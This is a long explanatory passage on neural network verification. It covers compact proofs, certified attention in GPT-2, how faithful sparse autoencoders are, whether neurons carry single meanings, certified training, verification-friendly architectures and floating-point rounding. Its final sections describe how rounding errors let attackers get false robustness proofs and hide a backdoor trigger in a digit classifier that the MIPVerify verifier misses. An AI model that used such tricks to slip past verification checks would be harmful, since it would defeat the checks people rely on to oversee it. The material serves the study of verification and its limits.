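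The main obstacle was error with no known structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The explanation describes the main pattern in each matrix and leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. These remainders largely cancel in the actual product, but without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof must assume the worst case, in which they all add up. For example, a thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. Even in these one-layer models, the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

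Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up across layers. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle. They suggest estimating the typical error instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

Later work has used the method mostly to judge explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares two accounts of networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as hours on a clock. One account gave useful accuracy bounds for most of the trained networks, while the other gave useless ones. In one example, the bounds were 100% and 0% respectively. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) extends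 the approach to crosscoders, which are separate networks trained to describe the activations of several layers with one set of features. The paper bounds the error of that description layer by layer, so unexplained errors could build up here too.

### Circuits that hold across a region

Many explanations identify a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour on its own. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing everything outside it at constant values and comparing outputs on sample inputs.

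A circuit can pass this test and still be wrong on nearby inputs. In the example network, a circuit consisting of h1 alone, with h2 fixed at 0, outputs 1 at (0.5, 0.5), as does the full network. At (0.6, 0.4) the circuit still outputs 1, but the network outputs 1.2. Around (0, 0.5), h2 stays at 0 even if each input changes by up to 0.1, so the circuit matches the network throughout that region.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that circuits in image classifiers agree with the full network. The network and a copy of the circuit are joined at the input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. An algorithm then removes components one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. It may stop too early, because two components that cancel each other can each look essential even if removing both would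 change nothing. The paper therefore also gives algorithms with stronger guarantees of minimality.

The resulting circuits are faithful to the network's outputs throughout the region, but they don't come with a meaning for each component. The verifier also has to analyse the full network to prove that they are faithful. The proof therefore makes the circuits more reliable as explanations, but they don't make verification easier.

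### Certified attention in GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend findings about single inputs to neighbourhoods in a pretrained language model. Their main subject is GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. They ask three things about an attention head when the vectors that represent the words change slightly:

- whether the same positions still get the most attention
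- whether chosen positions still get at least a given share of it
- how concentrated the attention remains

The method uses the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1 by design. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The ranges alone allow the first two to both be 0.5, but for the sum to be 1, the third would then have to be 0, which is below its minimum. With the sum fixed at 1, the second can be at most 0.3, and the first exceeds each of the others by at least 0.2. This constraint on intermediate values works much like an invariant in a program, except that it comes from the architecture and not from interpreting the trained parameters.

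To keep track of the products inside attention, Zhang and colleagues use a version of zonotopes that allows noise terms to be multiplied together. With changes of up to 0.001 in each coordinate, they certified that the most-attended position stays the same in these shares of cases:

| GPT-2 small | New method | Most that attacks leave possible | Interval analysis | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
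| Second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% |

On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, 41.1% of cases in the second layer were certified for changes half as large, which took about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks ruled out certifying more than 90.9% of cases.

The certificates also distinguished two heads that earlier research had put in the same category. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first layer, as attending to an earlier copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences with a repeated name. With changes of up to 0.0005, they certified head 0.10 on all 60 sentences and head 0.1 on only one. Ordinary inspection had already hinted at this difference, because without any change head 0.10 behaved as expected on all 60 sentences and head 0.1 on 36.

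A head can have stable attention without being important to the task. In a tiny model with two heads, the more stable head did little for the task, while the other shifted its attention to follow the input, as the task required. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% after removing the stable head, compared with 78.5% after removing the head with the smaller gradient, a common pruning rule.

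For GPT-2, only the first-layer results on the most-attended position rest entirely on proved bounds. For the second layer and the model's output, the method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function, estimates the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor. On a small four-layer model, this estimate was at least 75 times smaller than the proved bound. Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but sampling can only provide evidence for a bound, not prove it.

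The certificates do not cover the attention heads in GPT-2's deeper layers. The next word was certified in 45 of 50 cases when compared with only the 20 leading candidates, but in 20 of 50 when compared with the full vocabulary. The permitted changes, 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. They are too small to turn one token into another, so these certificates, like the Lipschitz ones for text, cover only the original sentence.

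### Interpretations of a stand-in

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026), who developed one of the methods for merging similar neurons, object to a more basic step in current practice. They point out that many explanations of language models describe a second network trained to imitate part of the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reconstructs the model's internal vector from a small number of active "features", and a transcoder imitates the output of the dense layers between two attention steps. Researchers label the features because the model's own neurons seem too hard to interpret. The labels therefore describe the model only if the second network imitates it faithfully.

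They first tested how stable the features are when someone rephrases a sentence. In their opening example, the word "culture" activates features about growing a pathogen, but after a small wording change the main features concern workplace culture. A safety reviewer who relied on the features would block the first request and allow the second.

Across five families of open models, researchers compared the stand-ins' 20 most active features before and after rephrasing a sentence. When they replaced one word with a synonym, an average of roughly 11 to 18 features were in both top-20 lists, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average was roughly 5 to 14. These differences don't necessarily mean the stand-ins are wrong, because the model's own computation may change with the wording. For example, GPT-2's predicted next token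 changed for 21% of the one-word replacements.

To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff measure faithfulness directly. For a transcoder T that imitates dense layers M, they look for the smallest δ such that

|M(v) − T(v)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for all v in a given set

The set encloses the internal vectors that sampled rephrasings of a sentence produce. A verifier proves an upper bound on δ, and attacks provide a lower bound. For the sparse autoencoder in layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved bound was typically below 1, about as large as the shifts that rephrasing causes in the model itself. Both bounds were higher in later layers. Since the lower bound also rose, a loose verifier can't fully explain the rise in the upper bound. Ladner and Althoff consider the stand-ins in those layers arguably too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation.

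Training can reduce the problem. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer-6 autoencoder to minimise a verifier's bound on its error, the proved δ fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14. However, only two or three of the original top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rephrasing. This is a lower bound, so the true number may be higher, but Ladner and Althoff attribute the result mainly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

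Their proofs cover one layer at a time and assume that the set at each layer contains every vector that can arrive there. To verify the whole model, they would have to show that each block's outputs stay within the set assumed for the next block. Their sets are still too small for this, by a factor of five at layer 6. Even a faithful stand-in could lack a feature for some dangerous concept, and then no label would reveal that concept.

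### Do neurons have meanings at all?

Stand-ins would be unnecessary if people could interpret the model's own neurons, but for several years most researchers thought people could not. The AI company Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Its best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons.

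In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who had helped find the original examples, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he concluded that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that both share. He also describes neurons that grow from one meaning into related ones during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the string "iy".

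Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

Other studies support parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.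 One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the word "John".

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and substituted values simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

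Some researchers doubt that this amounts to understanding the model. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, since someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they produce an answer together. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes a related point about definitions. Two researchers can agree on all the data but disagree about whether a neuron has one meaning, because it may, for example, have a short description without having a single causal role.

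### From labels to predicates

The neuron studies provide labels and experimental evidence that many of the labels are accurate. If the labels are accurate, researchers could explain the model directly, without having to prove that a stand-in matches it. But a description that is right 95% of the time cannot serve as a predicate in a proof, because a single exception can invalidate the proof.

Weak activations are a further difficulty. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Leaving them out makes an explanation much simpler, but a proof would need a worst-case bound on everything left out. Many small effects without a known pattern also made the shorter proofs fail for the models that pick the largest of four numbers.

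The strong activations are numerous too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction might therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a clear label.

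Many labels also refer to things that nobody has defined mathematically. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, so Gross and colleagues could state what the network should do and prove how often it does so. Someone would have to specify which of all possible texts call for the name "John" to turn that label into a predicate.

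## Can a network be trained or built to be easier to verify?

A programmer often chooses a constant for a reason that a proof can reuse. If a lookup table has 256 entries because an 8-bit index cannot exceed 255, the same fact proves that every access stays inside the table. A network's weights have no such reasons behind them. Training might set a weight to 0.0371 because that value lowers the loss, which measures the network's errors on the training data. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because it covers inputs outside the data set.

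Developers can train a network to be easier to verify by using a loss that includes the bounds a verifier will later compute. Training then adjusts every weight to make the proof more likely to succeed, so developers can search for a network that has a proof instead of having to find one for a finished network.

### Software written for proof

Programmers make software easier to verify mostly by giving up difficult constructs. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed ten rules for safety-critical C code. The rules ban recursion and memory allocation after start-up, and require every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a tool can check. A bounded model checker can then unroll each loop to its limit and cover every run, so it needs no loop invariant.

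The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, designed the code and the proof together, as Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in 2009. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. They then wrote the C version by hand, without function pointers, goto statements or pointers to local variables. They also left most decisions about memory to the programs that run on the kernel. Interrupts could take effect only at a few chosen points, which removed most of the event orderings the proof would otherwise have had to cover.

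These restrictions mainly made more work for the team, and the finished kernel was about as fast as comparable ones. Similar restrictions on a neural network usually make it less accurate.

### Fewer unstable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, apply the same co-design principle to networks. They start from adversarial training, in which the network learns from training images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes, and make three simple changes. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero, and a second step removes those below 0.001, which leaves fewer terms in the verifier's equations. The third change removes any ReLU that is on, or off, for more than 90% of the training images and treats it as always being in that state. Test accuracy barely changed, whereas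 few programmers would delete a branch of a program because it runs for less than 10% of inputs.

Their main contribution is a penalty for unstable ReLUs. If a ReLU's input has lower bound l and upper bound u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative exactly when the bounds have opposite signs, in which case the verifier might have to split the ReLU. For h1 in the example network, u = 2 and l = −2, and the penalty is about 0.995. On the smaller input set where x1 + x2 lies between 0.1 and 1.4, the penalty is about −0.81. A count of unstable ReLUs would not work as a penalty, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so training has no gradient to use. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which can make a stable ReLU appear unstable but never makes an unstable one appear stable.

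On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.1, the steps had the following effect:

| Training, with each row adding one step | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| Removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
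| Penalty for unstable ReLUs | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The verifier had an hour per image for the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes for the others.

The stability penalty reduced test accuracy more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a distance of 8/255, or eight brightness levels per colour value, it raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered test accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share of images that withstood an attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the penalty made the network easier to prove robust without making it more robust. By contrast, on digits at a distance of 0.3, a larger network resisted attacks slightly better than the small one, but its certified accuracy was 59.60% instead of 80.68% because the verifier ran out of time more often.

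### Training on interval bounds

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds on the network's output into the loss. The simplest version, interval bound propagation or IBP, works as follows for each training image:

1. Use interval analysis to find the range of every class score over all permitted changes to the image.
2. Combine the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of all the others.
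3. Compute the usual loss on this combination and adjust the weights to reduce it.

If the correct class still scores highest in step 2, the computation proves that the network is robust around that image. Training usually starts with a distance of zero and increases it gradually, because the ranges at the full distance would be too wide for an untrained network.

The example network shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose training can change the weights on x2 from 1 and −1 to w and −w:

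y = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

For w between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 2, while the interval bound is 2 + 2w. Reducing w from 1 to 0.25 lowers the bound from 4 to 2.5, but it also makes the network respond much less to x2. At (0, 1), the network outputs 0.25 instead of 1. If the task depends on x2, the network will make more mistakes.

Interval bounds are among the loosest available, yet training on them gives better results than training on tighter linear bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier work. One is that tighter bounds add jumps to the loss, which make it harder to minimise. The other is that training on intervals leads to weights for which interval bounds are accurate, as happens when w shrinks.

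### Mixing attacks and bounds

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because a worse image than the one it found may exist. Interval bounds give an upper bound. Adversarial training minimises the first and tends to produce accurate networks that are hard to verify, while IBP minimises the second and produces less accurate networks that are easy to verify. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, propose several ways to combine the two. The simplest is MTL-IBP, a weighted average:

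loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the attacked image) + α × (loss on the interval bounds)

The result may be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss. This does not affect soundness, since a verifier checks the finished network separately.

De Palma and colleagues found that the α that brings the average closest to the true worst-case loss does not necessarily give the best network. They argue that the important property is being able to tune the method smoothly between the two extremes. An earlier method, SABR, can also be tuned this way. It computes interval bounds for a small box around the attacked image, and the size of the box plays the role of α.

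Melis and colleagues tested a related method with values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy rose as α decreased. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but it fell sharply once α dropped below a certain value.

### How much certified training achieves

Ladner and colleagues describe six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for a benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

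| Dataset and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

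At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard CNN-7 but may be more robust. If all the timed-out images were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the CNN-7. So certified training has not removed the need for fast verifiers. At 8/255 there are few timeouts, so a faster verifier could add little, and further progress has to come from training more robust networks.

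Melis and colleagues measure the price in accuracy more directly. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. It then trains a second network of the same design to match the teacher's predictions even on attacked images, while also lowering the interval loss:

| Dataset and distance | Teacher's accuracy | AD-CERT accuracy | AD-CERT certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
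| Digits, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

They put the teachers' certified accuracy at roughly zero, because α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images for each teacher within 1,000 seconds per image. However, at 2/255 the CIFAR-10 teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of images, compared with 68.39% for the AD-CERT network, so the teacher may be more robust even though nobody can prove it. The total loss of accuracy is larger still, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy. Image classifiers trained without any robustness goal get well over 90% on CIFAR-10.

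SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz design, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, higher than any of the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues list. It does worse than AD-CERT at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

### Is certified training still improving?

Published comparisons usually report one result per method, although each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tried 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark to find the best trade-offs each method can reach. On CIFAR-10 at distance 8/255, plain IBP, introduced in 2018, was still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy had priority. The newer methods were clearly better only at smaller distances. Much of their apparent progress at larger distances came from poor tuning of the older methods.

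They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. Test results on CIFAR-10 were always worse when they chose settings using separate images instead. The VNN-COMP networks come from the same software library, and their accuracies may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

Checking the results also takes a lot of computation. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which settings performed best. Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of raising time limits to verify a few more images.

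One recent result appears to contradict the case for certified training. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report that IBP certified 78% of handwritten digits but almost nothing on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training reached 94% on CIFAR-10 at small perturbations. The 94% figure is plausible if the perturbations were small enough to leave few ReLUs unstable. But 78% is low for IBP on digits. Melis and colleagues list 98.26% at a distance of 0.1 and 93.80% at 0.3, so weaker training may explain part of the disagreement.

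Developers can also use certified training for other properties. For another 2026 benchmark, a team trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor together with a function that measures how far the aircraft is from its target state. The property to verify is that the controller brings the aircraft back to that state from anywhere in a given region. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12, while no other tool proved it in any.

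The property encoded in the training loss has to match the one the verifier checks. Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers have found mismatches even for simple robustness, and propose a single specification language that compiles to both a training loss and a verifier's input.

### Binarised networks

Developers can also choose a network design that suits existing solvers. In a binarised network, every weight is 1 or −1 and every neuron outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron has three inputs a, b and c with weights 1, −1 and 1, and is on when a − b + c ≥ 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives

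a + (1 − b) + c ≥ 2

So the neuron is on exactly when at least two of the statements "a", "not b" and "c" are true. A SAT solver, which decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be satisfied, can work with such statements directly. Rounding is not a concern because the solver only has to count.

This was not enough to make verification fast. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) observe that binarised networks had until then been even harder to verify than ordinary ones, partly because verifiers translated each count into many ordinary clauses. They instead modified a solver to keep a running count for each neuron, which made it more than a hundred times faster.

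Changes to training also made verification faster. Setting some weights to zero helps, but the usual method zeroed far more weights in some layers than in others. Spreading the zeros more evenly sped up verification by two to five orders of magnitude. Adding a penalty to keep the thresholds low gave another speedup of up to several thousand times, because a statement like "at least 2 of 50" is easier for the solver than "at least 25 of 50".

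The resulting verifier was 338 to 2,440 times faster than an exact verifier was on ordinary networks of the same architecture, with similar certified accuracy in most cases. That comparison predates α,β-CROWN, so the advantage over today's tools is probably smaller. Binarised networks also tend to be less accurate. One of the small networks in the paper, trained without protection against attacks, reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

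*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) uses the simple structure to give stronger guarantees. Its solver handles these counting constraints natively and writes out a proof that a separate, formally verified program can check. The method can also answer quantitative questions, such as how many of the permitted inputs violate a property, which is infeasible for most other kinds of network.

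General-purpose verifiers gain little from binarisation. VNN-COMP 2026 included 45 problems on three binarised networks that recognise traffic signs. No tool proved any of the properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so at most nine can be true. Linear bounds fit these networks badly because a binarised neuron jumps from 0 to 1, whereas a ReLU changes gradually. Two of the networks also contain real-valued parameters and recognise about 95–96% of German signs. The entirely binary one recognises 81.5%, though it also works with smaller images.

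### Logic-gate networks

Logic-gate networks go further and replace neurons with two-input digital logic gates, such as AND or XOR. The connections between gates are random and fixed. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input operations, and the weights are adjusted. Afterwards, each gate keeps a single operation. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose block contains the most ones.

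This design avoids dense layers, where tracking the relations between neurons takes a lot of computation. A layer of 300 gates has 600 incoming connections, while a fully connected layer of 300 neurons with 300 inputs has 90,000. A few clauses describe each gate exactly.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used such networks to prove fairness over the entire input space. They used a SAT solver on two copies of the network to search for two people who differ only in, say, ethnicity, but whom the network classifies differently while being confident about one of them. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the ones in the output. If no such pair exists, the network is fair at that level of confidence. They repeated the search to find the lowest level at which the guarantee holds.

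The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and used five tables of personal data for tasks such as predicting income or credit risk. The solver finished within eight hours for every network except the larger ones for the German Credit dataset, which has 16 features, compared with seven to nine in the others. Kresse and colleagues describe the networks' accuracy as strong.

These tasks are much smaller than image recognition, and the networks receive each number only as one of at most 20 ranges. Logic-gate networks can learn to classify digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, but these experiments don't show that a solver could prove global fairness or robustness at that size.

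### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. The small example network can be written in this way, with one function per group:

y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1)

A verifier can prove y ≤ 2 by checking each of the four functions separately. In general, to prove an upper bound, it must solve one linear program per group to look for an input where every function in the group exceeds the bound. If no group has such an input, the bound holds.

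Lower bounds take more work to verify, because the output violates the bound only where every group is below it. But with few inputs, the number of cases is manageable. In a network with two inputs and 64 linear functions, the lines where the functions equal the bound divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions. The same functions are above the bound throughout each region, so the verifier can check the regions one by one.

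Ladner and colleagues report that five tools solved all 32 lattice problems in VNN-COMP 2026. None of the networks was larger than this example. All had random weights, so the result doesn't show how well lattice networks learn. Lattice networks can in principle represent any ReLU network, but they may need a separate linear function for each affine piece of the original, and a deep network can have a huge number of pieces.

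### Decision trees in place of networks

Another option is to train an ordinary network and then replace it with a program. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which turns a network that controls a system into a decision tree, nested if-statements that each compare one input with a constant.

VIPER first runs the system with the network in control and records the network's action in each state. It fits a tree to these examples, runs the system with the tree in control, and records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. These records become new examples for the next tree. Without these new examples, a small mistake could take the tree into states that the network never visited, where the tree would have nothing to imitate. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences, so the tree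 can differ from the network where the choice of action hardly matters.

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and chooses one action in each, so a solver can easily combine it with equations for how the system moves. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Each tree performed as well as the network it replaced. The proofs apply only to the trees, so a developer would have to deploy the tree instead of the network.

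Trees are poorly suited to boundaries that depend on several inputs at once. Suppose the example network raises an alarm when y exceeds 1.5. A tree with the single test x1 > 0.75 gives the same answer on 98.4% of the input square. It misses the alarms in two small triangles where x1 is between 0.5 and 0.75 and x2 is close to 1 or −1. The triangles have diagonal edges, which further tests can only approximate with a staircase. An image classifier has to combine thousands of pixels, few of which mean much on their own, and a tree would need far too many tests to do this. Even for Pong, VIPER's trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the pixels.

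## Does a proof over real numbers hold for the network that runs?

Most network verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. The computer that runs the network rounds the result of almost every operation. A property proved over the reals can therefore fail for the running network. The difference is usually tiny, but researchers have built networks in which it changes the answer completely.

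### How rounding changes a function

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, and the gap doubles at each power of two. Under IEEE 754, the usual standard for this arithmetic, each basic operation returns the representable number closest to the exact result.

Two roundings cause the drop in the SoftSign example from Manino and colleagues, where x / (|x| + 1) falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 as the input rises from 15 to about 15.00000286:

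1. Adding 1 to the larger input gives about 16.00000286. Above 16, representable numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, and this sum is exactly halfway between two of them. The rule for ties picks the upper one, about 16.0000038.
2. The denominator is now slightly too large, so the division gives about 0.93749996. The nearest representable number is about 0.93749994.

Without rounding, the function would have risen by about 0.00000001, much less than the gap between neighbouring numbers at that point.

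Some properties proved over the reals also hold in 32-bit arithmetic, such as y ≤ 2 in the small example network. Rounding can raise h1 and h2 by at most 0.00000009 in total. The next representable number above 2 is 0.00000024 away, so the final addition rounds back down to 2. But a proof over the reals doesn't include this argument about rounding.

### Why one network file can give several answers

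Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A property requiring the sum to be at most 0.6 holds only for the second order. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and a neuron connected to every pixel of a digit image adds 784 products.

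A network file usually doesn't specify the order of arithmetic operations. Manino and colleagues note that the ONNX format omits too many implementation details for verification at this level. The software that runs the network chooses an order that is fast on the available hardware. A graphics processor, for example, splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. *TAO* (2025) also lists kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one, and variation in hardware scheduling as causes of differing results. Developers can force repeatable results, but this makes the network slower and takes considerable engineering.

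In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways the PyTorch library can compute the same convolutional layer. The five usually had different rounding errors, and the largest came from the Winograd algorithm, which saves time by rearranging the arithmetic. When they changed one pixel by less than a millionth, the class scores changed irregularly even though no ReLU switched on or off.

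### How program verifiers treat arithmetic

A verifier for C programs has to follow the machine's number formats, so it counts the SoftSign assertion as false. The program text also fixes the order of the additions, unless the developer lets the compiler reorder them.

Software engineers have good reason to care about number formats. Manino and colleagues recall that a conversion error between number types led to the loss of a $370 million rocket. Even C does not fix every numerical result, because the accuracy of functions such as tanh depends on the mathematical library. A proof may therefore hold for one library and fail for another.

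Translating a network into C would give it a precise meaning, but program verifiers can so far handle only small networks. Most network verifiers use the real-number model. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

### False proofs near the decision boundary

Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit this assumption. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the network and property into a mixed-integer program. They used classifiers for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. For each test image, the attack has three steps:

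1. Adjust the brightness until MIPVerify can only just prove the network robust around the image. Making the image darker by one part in ten million would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted image that comes closest to changing the predicted class.
3. Change the pixels of that image at random by up to 0.0000002 until the running network misclassifies it.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts (64 images on each of the five implementations). Each success produced an image that MIPVerify had "proved" could not exist. Winograd was the most vulnerable, with 32 successes in 64 attempts, compared with 8 to 18 for each of the others.

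The same images did not lead CROWN to a false certification, because its bounds were too loose to certify any of the adjusted originals. To attack CROWN, Jia and Rinard built a network with constants chosen so that, over the reals, one neuron's input could reach zero but never exceed it. They gave the competing class a fixed score of 0.0000001. CROWN's bounds implied that the neuron always stays off. When the network ran, rounding errors turned the neuron on for some permitted inputs and changed the predicted class in all five implementations.

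### Backdoors that a verifier misses

An attacker who designs the network can make the effect of rounding much larger. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used a neuron that adds three numbers, ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. At that size, 64-bit numbers are at least 4 apart, so adding 1 to ω changes nothing:

(ω − ω) + 1 = 1
(ω + 1) − ω = 0

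The running network uses the first order. The solvers inside MIPVerify computed 0, the same result as the second order, and did not detect that the neuron could turn on. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

They then used this neuron as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the classifier adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every test image, and the property allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, so an attacker could change the answer for any image. MIPVerify should therefore have reported that 100% of the images were vulnerable or already misclassified. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

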